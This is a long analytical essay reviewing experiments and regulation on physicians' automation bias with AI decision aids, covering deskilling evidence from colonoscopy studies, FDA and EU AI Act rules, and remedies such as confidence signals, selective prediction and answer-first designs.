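*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) found that physicians change their decisions after getting advice from software. If they never did, leaving the choice to them would be safe, but the software would be useless. In the trial, fifty US physicians watched a video of an actor with chest pain, looked at the patient's ECG and answered four questions about what to do. After each answer, they got advice from GPT-4 and could change their answer. For two questions, everyone read the same prepared response, and for the other two, they put their own questions to the model.

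Half of the physicians were randomly assigned to see a white man as the patient and half a Black woman, with the same script. After the advice, accuracy rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw the man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw the woman. The gains were similar, so the advice didn't widen any difference in how physicians treated the two patients.

No group reconsidered its answers without GPT-4, so some of the improvement may have come from reconsidering alone. GPT-4 also had an advantage, because the researchers gave it a text summary that described the subtle ECG change, while the physicians had to find it in the image. The researchers doubt that this mattered much, since the patient's risk category would have been the same without the ECG change.

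Much of the improvement occurred on the question about immediate care, and it depended on the advice being good. Only 12% of the physicians first gave the right answer, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and send the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% wanted a low dose and a stress test within two or three days. The 2023 version of GPT-4 recommended the emergency department, but when Goh and colleagues repeated the question in May 2024, newer versions sometimes recommended the stress test, which might have confirmed a physician's wrong plan. Being willing to change their answers would have helped these physicians only when the model was right, and the study did not include deliberately wrong advice to test whether the physicians would recognize it.

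### Dividing the responsibility

Physicians may need a reason to use their judgement as well as the opportunity. One proposal is to hold them responsible for the result. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested several ways of dividing responsibility between physicians and an AI's developers. Their experiment concerned diagnosis, but the same question applies to treatment.

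Liu and Wu randomly assigned 96 Chinese hospital physicians to four groups of 24. Everyone diagnosed ten written cases from a licensing exam, stated their confidence, and then saw a diagnosis and reasons from GPT-5.2. If the AI's diagnosis differed from theirs, they could revise their own. One group had first read that the physician bore full responsibility, and another that physicians and developers shared it equally. In a third group, called "dynamic", a reminder of responsibility appeared when the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group got no statement about responsibility.

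| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| Reminder at disagreement | 71.7% | 0.04 |

Giving physicians full responsibility made no detectable difference, which agrees with the earlier finding that accountability didn't significantly change airline pilots' performance. Physicians who shared responsibility equally were much worse than the control group at judging their own accuracy. They also made fewer correct diagnoses, though that difference could be due to chance. Physicians who received the reminder did best on both measures.

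Liu and Wu suggest that sharing responsibility made physicians less vigilant, but they didn't measure how responsible anyone felt. The equal and reminder groups both agreed with the AI and revised their diagnoses more often than the control group, and all the physicians had advice from the same model, so it is somewhat puzzling that one group ended up with fewer correct answers and the other with more. Liu and Wu don't report how often GPT-5.2 was right, which would help to explain this. With 24 physicians in a group, it would be unwise to rely on the size of any of these effects until someone repeats the experiment.

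The reminder may also have worked just by getting physicians to think again, regardless of what it said about responsibility. The program could show it only because each physician had already committed to a diagnosis. When the physician and the AI agreed, the program went straight to the next case, so it could not catch a mistake they shared. If a treatment aid displayed its suggestion before the physician chose a treatment, the program would have no disagreement to detect.

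### The American test of independent review

Legislators have relied on much the same premises, but the treatment experiments support them unevenly. The premise that physicians are free to disagree with an aid has the best support. Physicians gave the drug to more than half of the "low" patients in the first Vinas experiment, and many Danish physicians ignored an AI's result altogether. Physicians often have independent evidence, but an aid can influence what evidence they collect. The premise that physicians can spot errors has the least support. None of these experiments tested the premise about time, because none varied how long the physicians had.

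In the United States, reserved choice can exempt software from regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device, which means that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't oversee it as one. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that the agency issued on 29 January to replace a version three weeks old, explains the four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

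1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns such as an ECG trace or a genetic sequence.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations about it.
4. Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

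Software that reads head scans fails the first condition and remains a device. A program that recommends drugs from the patient's records may pass all four. If it does, the physician's review replaces the regulator's, so it matters a great deal whether the physician does the review. But the fourth condition concerns the developer's intent, so the developer doesn't have to show that physicians given the basis for a recommendation review it, or that they catch errors when they do.

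The FDA's approach does include the premise about time. The CITI Program, which trains people in research compliance, explains that software for critical, urgent decisions generally fails the fourth condition because clinicians lack the time to review the basis for its recommendations. According to the law firm AGG's summary, *(Don't Fear) the Regulator*, the FDA points out that automation bias can lead clinicians to rely too much on software, especially when time is short. The National Law Review adds that the agency will consider how automated the software is.

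These three accounts concern the guidance as revised in January 2026. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which covers the 6 January version, criticizes the FDA for leaving unclear when a decision counts as time-critical. The later version at least gives an example, in which software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test can escape oversight, but the same software remains a device if it predicts an event within the next 24 hours. This distinction depends on the urgency of the disease and ignores how many patients are waiting, though a busy physician may have as little time for the first prediction as for the second.

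The guidance is more lenient about software that gives a single answer. Software that gives a specific directive fails the third condition because it directs the physician's judgement. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of its examples is a program that recommends a particular antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

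There is a good reason to list only one drug, since adding inferior ones would help nobody. But part of the physician's job is to judge whether only one drug is appropriate, and seeing a single name on the screen gives them less reason to do so. In the Tomahawk experiment, Cummings found automation bias when the software recommended a single course of action.

Showing physicians the basis for a recommendation also protects less than it appears to. According to the CITI Program, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language the patients the software is for, the data it needs, how they developed and validated it, and its known limitations. A physician who learns from this that the software did badly on kidney patients knows when to be careful. Reasons for an individual recommendation are less reliable, and GPT-4o's explanations made the medical students worse at catching its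 wrong advice about drugs. A physician can review the basis independently only if they know enough to find fault with it.

### The European rule and its date

In the European Union, leaving the choice to a person doesn't by itself exempt an aid from regulation. In the European Commission's consolidated text of the AI Act, Article 14's duty to help overseers stay aware of automation bias applies "in particular" to high-risk systems that provide information or recommendations for decisions made by people. American law treats a professional's ability to review a recommendation as a reason for less oversight, while Article 14 treats recommendations as a likely source of over-reliance. The experiments with physicians support the European view of the risk more than the American one, but they don't show that awareness of automation bias reduces the risk.

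Article 14 does not apply to medical devices yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed the duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. These duties will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products such as medical devices, and from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists separately, such as biometric identification. A system already on the market before the relevant date will be covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A hospital could therefore keep using an unchanged treatment recommender for years without Article 14 ever applying to it.

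Manufacturers wanted more than a delay. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, industry associations asked for medical AI to be regulated only under the existing rules for medical devices. The European Parliament proposed a change in that direction, but it was rejected in the final compromise. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers may certify themselves can still fall outside the high-risk category. Team-NB, an association of the organisations that assess devices for the European market, confirms in *Artificial intelligence council parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules* that the AI Act's requirements will apply directly to the rest.

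The duty to enable awareness falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that this focus on the provider neglects the system's design and the setting where people use it, both of which can cause the bias. It also argues that authorities will find an awareness requirement hard to enforce. The point about setting is persuasive for medicine, because a developer can warn physicians about automation bias, but the hospital decides how many patients they see in an hour and whether they must record their own choice before the software shows its suggestion.

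Article 14 does let a provider specify measures for the hospital to carry out, which could include either of these. But the European Union's July regulation also loosened a separate duty on organisations that use AI. They previously had to ensure that their staff understood AI sufficiently, and now have to take measures to help staff develop that understanding.

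## Do skills fade when an aid does part of the work?

Leaving the choice to physicians protects patients only as long as physicians can recognise wrong advice. Most of today's physicians learned to do that before they had a decision aid. Years of using one might weaken the skill, and trainees who have an aid from their first day might never acquire it.

People use the word "deskilling" for several different problems. With the head-scan software imagined earlier, they would look like this:

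| Problem | Example | What a researcher would expect to see |
|---|---|---|
| Decay | After years with the software, a radiologist can no longer recognise thin bleeds | Unaided performance falls slowly, even when the radiologist tries hard, and recovers only with practice |
| Failure to learn | A trainee who has always had the software never learns to recognise them | Unaided performance never reaches the level of trainees who learned without it |
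| Lower effort | A radiologist could still find a thin bleed but searches less carefully on a day without the software | Unaided performance falls quickly, and recovers quickly once there is a reason to look harder |
| Loss of readiness | The software fails mid-shift, and the radiologist doesn't know which scans still need a reading | Trouble just after the failure, even for someone who does well when working alone from the start |

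Strictly speaking, deskilling means losing an ability, so only decay counts. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* calls failure to learn a skill "never-skilling", which was probably the main problem for the Patriot crews of 2003, since the Army had trained them largely with rote drills. The remedies also differ, since more practice should help a radiologist whose skill has decayed but may do little for one who has the skill and isn't using it.

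### Colonoscopy in Poland

Much of the current worry about physicians losing skills comes from one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025). It covers four Polish clinics that introduced AI at the end of 2021 to mark polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. Some polyps are adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An endoscopist's adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

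The clinics were taking part in a randomised trial in which the AI came on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. Budzyń and colleagues compared unaided colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI arrived with those from AI-off days in the three months after. They left out each clinic's first 100 colonoscopies after the AI arrived, to give people time to get used to it. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience.

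| | Before the AI | After, AI off | After, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Endoscopist found an adenoma | 226 (28.4%) | 145 (22.4%) | 186 (25.3%) |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjusting for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31% lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89). Detection fell at all four clinics.

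A researcher who compared only AI-on days with AI-off days would credit the aid with a gain of about three points, even though the same endoscopists had done at least as well before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier randomised trials may have exaggerated the benefit of such aids in this way, if the endoscopists in them also used the aid on other patients. Wang and Baiocchi warned of the same bias in trials that switch an aid on and off case by case. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that nobody can tell without checking how each of those trials was run.

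The endoscopists probably missed mostly small growths. They found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before (0.063 against 0.062) and slightly more cancers (8 against 6). In UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy*, the gastroenterologist Shazia Siddique explains that cancers and large polyps are easier to see. So it isn't clear how much the fall in detection harmed patients, if at all.

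### What else changed at the clinics

Nobody randomly assigned clinics to use the AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, and Budzyń and colleagues point out that this should have raised detection. But the later patients were also a little younger (a median of 59 against 62), which should have lowered it. The analysis adjusted for sex and age, though it recorded age only as under or over 60, and the reason for the colonoscopy was unknown for more than a third of patients.

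The clinics also did 1,382 diagnostic colonoscopies in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, thinks tired or hurried endoscopists could explain the fall. That's possible, but their total workload may have grown much less than this. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics used the freed capacity for diagnostic patients from the waiting list. The study counted only the diagnostic patients. Withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the instrument out, would have shown whether endoscopists were hurrying, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

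The fall was also uneven. The detection rate of the five female endoscopists dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while that of the 14 men dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later colonoscopies, and the five women account for roughly 26 of those. Rates also fell most at the two clinics where they had been highest. Siddique concludes that the best performers have the most to lose. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge another explanation, regression to the mean, because unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. This could explain why some rates fell more than others, but it doesn't obviously explain why the overall rate fell.

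Osmani's other objection is that three months is a very short time for someone with 27 years of experience to lose a skill. Budzyń and colleagues chose a short period to leave less time for other things to change. The objection is a stronger argument against skill loss than against reduced effort. After the AI arrived, the endoscopists still did 47% of their diagnostic colonoscopies without it, so they were still practising unaided. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to an aid become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. They cite an eye-tracking experiment in which people's eyes moved less over the image while an aid was on. That habit might persist when the aid is off, but the experiment didn't test this.

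The confidence interval for the fall accounts only for chance, not for these other changes. Budzyń and colleagues, replying to critics in December 2025, called their work "hypothesis-generating" and asked for proper trials. Sánchez likewise calls the result a "signal". The result is fair evidence that unaided detection got worse at these clinics, weaker evidence that the AI caused it, and very weak evidence that anyone lost a skill.

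### Japan and Norway

A larger study from Japan found no decline. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed one centre for three years, with an aid in half of its examination rooms. They matched 2,356 aided colonoscopies with 2,356 unaided ones by propensity score, pairing patients whose recorded characteristics made them about equally likely to get the aid. They report that among the 53 endoscopists, those who had detected adenomas in at least 25% of patients beforehand kept improving in their unaided work, while the rest showed no significant change.

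Matching makes the patients comparable, but it can't show how the endoscopists would have developed without the aid. They may have improved over the three years anyway, which could hide a loss of skill. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* finds the results reassuring but notes that the team included developers of the aid.

Henry and East (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, point out that endoscopists in the Japanese data found 31 invasive cancers without the aid and only 16 with it, so perhaps the aid distracts people with trivial growths. Okumura replies in *Reply to Henry and East* that the numbers are small and the cancers averaged about 20 mm, so unmeasured differences between the patients are a more likely cause. Both letters also cover high-grade adenomas, at 4.6% without the aid and 3.0% with it. Those percentages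 appear to be shares of the growths found, so an aid that finds many small growths would lower the percentage even if it found just as many high-grade adenomas. The counts were 79 without the aid and 72 with it.

The closest thing to a replication came in June 2026. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, had 13 Norwegian endoscopists work without an aid, then with one, then without it again, for 5,013 colonoscopies in all. They measured how often the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

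| Endoscopists | Before | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The aid helped the less experienced endoscopists while they had it. After its removal, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish endoscopists were still using the aid on other days, whereas the Norwegians had given it up, so the Polish effect may be temporary. A temporary effect would fit well with lower effort as the explanation, since people may search less carefully only while they are used to having help.

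But there are other ways to reconcile the two studies. The Norwegian measure ignores polyps under 5 mm, and the growths the Polish endoscopists missed were probably small. The experienced Norwegian endoscopists gained nothing from the aid, so they may never have relied on it. Their result is also imprecise. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, and the lower end would mean a fall from 28.3% to about 23%.

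### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots have worked with automation for much longer than endoscopists have. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots handle routine and unusual situations in a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. In the hardest condition, the pilots flew by hand from raw instrument readings.

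The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft reasonably well, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flying requires. *Use It or Lose It* (Werfelman, 2015) gives the example of keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. Casner and colleagues conclude that how well pilots keep these cognitive skills may depend on how actively they supervise the automation. Studies from the 1970s had found a similar difference between the two kinds of skill in pilots who took a break from flying.

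A simulator study of sixteen pilots can't settle the question, and without earlier tests of the same pilots, it is hard to say how much skill they had lost. The evidence on manual control is also mixed. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) wrote a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In reply, Budzyń and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann as evidence that heavy automation weakens pilots' manual skills.

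If the split is real, it is bad news for physicians who supervise decision aids, because their part of the work is mostly thinking. It doesn't apply neatly to colonoscopy, though, because searching the bowel wall for polyps is more like scanning instruments, which the pilots could still do.

*Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes the clearest example of decay, which comes from a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila's team. The accountants in the study had used an automated system for more than a decade, and when they lost it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. A decade without practice is a much more plausible cause of decay than three months of using AI on alternate days.

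### Learning with an aid

A person who practises a new task with an aid may perform it well without learning it. Shen and Tamkin, researchers at the AI company Anthropic, tested this with 52 software engineers who had to use an unfamiliar code library. All of them could search the web and read instructions, and a randomly chosen half also had an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. According to Lenharo, the AI group did particularly badly on questions about diagnosing errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work. Fan (2026) notes in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* that they weren't significantly faster at the task either.

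Other experiments Fan reviews show that the harm can be avoided. Bastani and colleagues gave about a thousand high-school students mathematics practice. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better than the control group during practice but 17% worse on a later exam taken without it. Students whose tutor gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better during practice and showed no detectable loss on the exam.

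In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) even found a benefit. Their 211 participants took supervised tests without AI, and those who had studied with it scored 0.27 standard deviations higher. A smaller gain remained a week later. The people who benefited had mostly asked the AI to explain concepts, while those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it. However, access to AI made people more likely to break the rules on the first test, which could have inflated that result.

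Fan proposes that the outcome depends on whether people do the thinking themselves. The evidence fits this, but the experiments randomised only the type of tool or access to it. People chose how to use the tool, and stronger students may ask for explanations more often.

A supervisor can't use someone's performance with an aid to judge what they have learned. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute alone, compared with 3.86 for those who had not asked. Their scores with AI had overestimated how well they would do without it. People chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more.

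Good trials with medical trainees are hard to find. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that endoscopists who had trained with an aid later performed better colonoscopies, but it is a retrospective study of only six people. The next best evidence comes from the seven less experienced Norwegians, whose performance did not detectably improve or decline, although three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. If the results of the experiments with students also hold for medical trainees, a trainee should learn more by reading a scan before seeing what the software flagged than by starting from the flags. Nobody seems to have tested this by later taking the software away.

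### When a skill may be let go

Some lost skills are not worth saving. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon quoted in Tanner's (2026) *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, they could handle many of those complications without opening it. Van de Sande and colleagues similarly describe "skill reallocation". An endoscopist with a reliable aid may spend less attention on spotting polyps and more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding how to handle each growth.

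They say the Polish study shows endoscopists already reallocating their attention, but the study didn't measure where their attention went. They also accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if hospitals don't preserve the abilities people need when the aid is absent, degraded or misleading.

An aid can be absent because of a cyberattack or a computer failure. How much this matters depends on how often it happens and whether the patient can wait. In 20 randomised trials that Budzyń and colleagues cite, aids raised adenoma detection by an average of 8.1 percentage points. If an aid had that effect when it was on, and endoscopists did 6 points worse than they used to when it was off, detection would still be higher overall unless the aid was off for more than 57% of colonoscopies. A clinic could also postpone most colonoscopies until the aid was working again, but a patient with a bleed in the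 skull can't wait. The loss would matter more if the true gain were smaller than in the trials. In the Polish clinics, detection with the aid on was no higher than it had been before the aid was introduced, so there was no gain to offset the loss.

The argument for letting a skill fade is weakest when people need that skill to catch the aid's errors. Suppose that an endoscopist alone finds 80 of 100 growths and an aid marks 85. If the endoscopist still searches properly and finds 9 of the 15 that the aid missed, together they find 94. If the endoscopist has come to rely on the marks and finds only 3 of the 15, the total is 88. The clinic would see an improvement on 80 and might not realise that it had lost most of the protection against the aid's misses. Levartovsky and Kopylov, two gastroenterologists who also wrote to the journal, fear this kind of loss. They add that current aids don't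 warn endoscopists who have left part of the bowel wall out of view.

### What hospitals do about it

Lenharo reports a 2026 survey of American health workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses were worried about losing skills. *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026) reports that hospitals are adding safeguards to preserve physicians' skills and independent judgement. Banner Health, an American hospital group, scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees, according to *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* (Dyrda, 2026).

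The most common proposal for preserving skills is regular work with the aid switched off, which Van de Sande and colleagues, Siddique, and Levartovsky and Kopylov all recommend. Cancer staff interviewed for *Perceptions of Health Care Professionals on the Integration and Use of AI* want a required amount of work without AI, and suggest that younger physicians redo by hand what the AI has done. Lung specialists surveyed for *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* also broadly support countermeasures, but the survey measured their opinions, not their skills.

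None of these sources reports a test of whether such measures work, and Yuichi Mori, who co-authored both the Polish and the Norwegian study, told Lenharo that there is "no established solution". The Polish results are a reason for caution about practice without AI, because those endoscopists worked without the aid nearly half the time and their unaided detection still fell. If the cause was lower effort, more days without AI might not help unless something also made people search harder on those days.

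Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to track performance with and without the aid separately. This would at least reveal a problem, but it takes a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, a clinic would need about 820 unaided colonoscopies from before the aid was introduced and another 820 from after. The Polish endoscopists averaged about 42 diagnostic colonoscopies each in the three months before the AI arrived. At that rate, one endoscopist would need about five years to do 820.

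## What reduces over-trust?

Regular work without the aid may preserve a physician's skill, but a hospital also needs physicians to use that skill while the aid is on. Most remedies for over-trust try to make people question advice more often. Such remedies tend to look better than they are, because people who reject more wrong advice usually reject more right advice too. Suppose a remedy raises the share of wrong advice that people override by Δ*p* and the share of right advice they override by Δ*q*. With two possible answers, then

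change in accuracy = (1 − *a*)Δ*p* − *a*Δ*q*

If an aid is right 95% of the time, a remedy that raises the share of wrong advice people override by ten percentage points improves accuracy only if it raises the share of right advice they reject by at most about half a point. A larger increase in rejected right advice may be acceptable when following wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting right advice.

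### A traffic light beside the advice

If physicians can't tell which advice is wrong, one solution is to show them where to look. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this with 72 physicians trained in using AI. Each physician diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

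Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw two cues, which the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva describes under the same title. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The other was a coloured signal based on three language models' average confidence that the recommendation at hand was right. The signal was red if that average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green at 100%.

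Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three cases with planted errors, it was about 15 points per case on those three. By the same reasoning, wrong advice had lowered physicians' scores by about 28 points per affected case in the team's 2025 trial, so the cues may have recovered around half of the loss. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and different physicians. The 7.6 points are also an average over all six cases, so we can't tell from them whether the cues made physicians reject correct advice more often.

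The errors in this trial were probably easy for the signal to detect. Researchers had inserted them, and a language model that would have diagnosed the case correctly can readily spot an inserted error. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, the case may well mislead other models too, and one of the three raters was GPT-5.1 itself. All three could then assign high confidence to the same wrong diagnosis.

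Even a good signal moves the problem as well as reducing it. In an invented example, an aid is right in 950 of 1,000 cases, and a red light appears for 40 of the 50 wrong recommendations and 95 of the 950 right ones:

| Signal | Right advice | Wrong advice | *p*/*q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None available | 950 | 50 | 19 |
| Red | 95 | 40 | 2.4 |
| Not red | 855 | 10 | 86 |

The physician now has 135 cases that need careful checking, and improving on the aid in those cases takes much less skill. But the light is itself a decision aid, and physicians can over-trust it. They have even less reason than before to check the other 865 cases, so they will probably miss the ten remaining errors.

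It isn't clear which of the two cues helped. An aid's statement of confidence may not help much. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) reports an online experiment on choosing healthier ingredients for a meal. People who saw a note when the AI was uncertain did not do detectably better than people who saw only its explanations. Among the medical students who chose drugs with GPT-4o, explanations of wrong advice did more harm when the students also saw the model's probabilities.

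### When the aid withholds its advice

A designer can hide advice that is likely to be wrong, a method called selective prediction. Developers usually evaluate it by simulation, combining physicians' unaided answers on the hidden cases with aided answers on the rest. This assumes that when advice is hidden, physicians decide as they would if they had no aid.

*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states. The patients had acute respiratory failure, as in the team's earlier experiment, and could have any combination of the same three possible causes or none. Clinicians decided whether to treat each cause, first in three cases without AI and then in six with it. Half of the clinicians, chosen at random, saw all of the model's predictions. The other half saw the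 message "the model defers to you" in place of predictions that were likely to be wrong.

The results below cover only the conditions that the model mostly got wrong:

| | No AI | Wrong prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a real condition untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

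Withholding the wrong predictions returned unnecessary treatment to its level without AI, but missed treatment stayed as high as when clinicians saw those predictions. Jabbour and colleagues point out that in acute respiratory failure, leaving a condition untreated may do more harm than treating one the patient doesn't have.

The rise in missed treatment from 31% to 42% is less certain than it looks in the table. The clinicians who saw the wrong predictions were chosen at random, but everyone did the unaided cases first, so tiredness might explain part of the rise. That seems unlikely, though, because tiredness would have to increase one kind of error without affecting the other.

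The researchers also used the true diagnoses, which no hospital would have, to decide which predictions to hide, so only about 11% of the hidden predictions were right. A real system would have to use the model's uncertainty instead, so it would still show high-confidence errors and would hide more correct predictions.

Softening the advice does not reliably prevent over-trust either. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) reports that when an AI merely listed "options to consider", clinicians chose the listed plans more often than they did unaided, whether the list was good (57% against 30%) or poor (18% against 2%).

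### Why silence reassures

Before they could continue, clinicians in the selective-prediction group had to confirm that a deferral meant neither that the patient had the condition nor that they didn't. Yet they left more conditions untreated. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians took the deferral as a sign that there was no disease, and that the predictions they could see came to mind more easily than the ones they couldn't. For a patient with both heart failure and pneumonia, this could happen as follows:

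1. The clinician is used to software that marks what it finds and leaves everything else unmarked. With such software, no mark really does mean that it found nothing.
2. The screen shows a high score for heart failure and a deferral for pneumonia. The clinician knows the rule about deferrals, but the blank still looks like the absence of a finding.
3. Heart failure explains why the patient is short of breath. With one good explanation, the clinician has less reason to look for a second.
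4. The clinician treats the heart failure and doesn't give antibiotics. Nothing on the screen suggests that anything is missing.

A study of mammograms supports the idea that people look less when software marks nothing. The test set had 60 mammograms, and the AI missed a cancer in 14 of them (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, radiologists' median sensitivity on such cases was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, and eye tracking showed that they looked less often and for less time. In this study the AI gave a wrong answer instead of withholding one, but either way the radiologist or clinician sees no warning.

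The treatment data fit this account only partly. If silence just made clinicians lean towards "no disease", they should also have given fewer unnecessary treatments than they did without AI. That happened among physician assistants and nurse practitioners, whose unnecessary treatments fell from 36% to 28% while missed treatments rose from 31% to 41%. Among physicians, unnecessary treatments rose from 40% to 43% and missed treatments from 32% to 43%, which looks more like confusion than reassurance. Clinicians also rated the cases as slightly harder when the aid deferred. The subgroups are too small to show which explanation is right.

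Missed treatments rose by only 2 points among clinicians who had used decision support before, compared with 13 points among those who hadn't. Experience may teach people what a deferral means, but the experienced clinicians were also older and more often physicians, which could also explain the difference. Asking about each condition separately is apparently not enough, since the survey already did that.

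### Who goes first

Another remedy is to have people commit to their own answer before they see the aid's. They can then compare the two, and a disagreement is hard to overlook.

In *To Trust or to Think*, 199 online participants looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified it correctly three times out of four. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation straight away. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the suggestion. These three obstacles did not differ detectably in their effects, so the researchers combined them:

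| | No AI | Advice straight away | Advice after an obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong advice | none given | 64% | 48% |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The obstacles tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, but people still did much worse on those questions than people without AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so the obstacles must have lowered accuracy when the AI was right, from about 72% with immediate advice to 67% with an obstacle, as calculated from the table. If these effects stayed the same at every error rate, the obstacles would lower overall accuracy for any aid that was wrong less than about one time in five. This estimate is rough, but most medical software worth buying should be wrong less often than that. Participants also found the system with obstacles more complex.

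Experts show the same pattern. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Those who recorded their own findings before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. When it disagreed with them, they rarely changed their minds and were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. In signal detection terms, answering first seems to have moved their criterion towards rejecting advice. The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, but seeing its findings first improved their accuracy only marginally because they also followed its errors. The order made little difference for findings that could threaten the animal's life.

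Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, found that wrong advice about a defendant's guilt harmed laypeople's accuracy more when they saw it before making their own judgment than when they saw it afterward. Researchers who plant errors are bound to notice this benefit of judging first, but they need an aid that is mostly right to see the possible drawback, which is that people may also make less use of correct advice.

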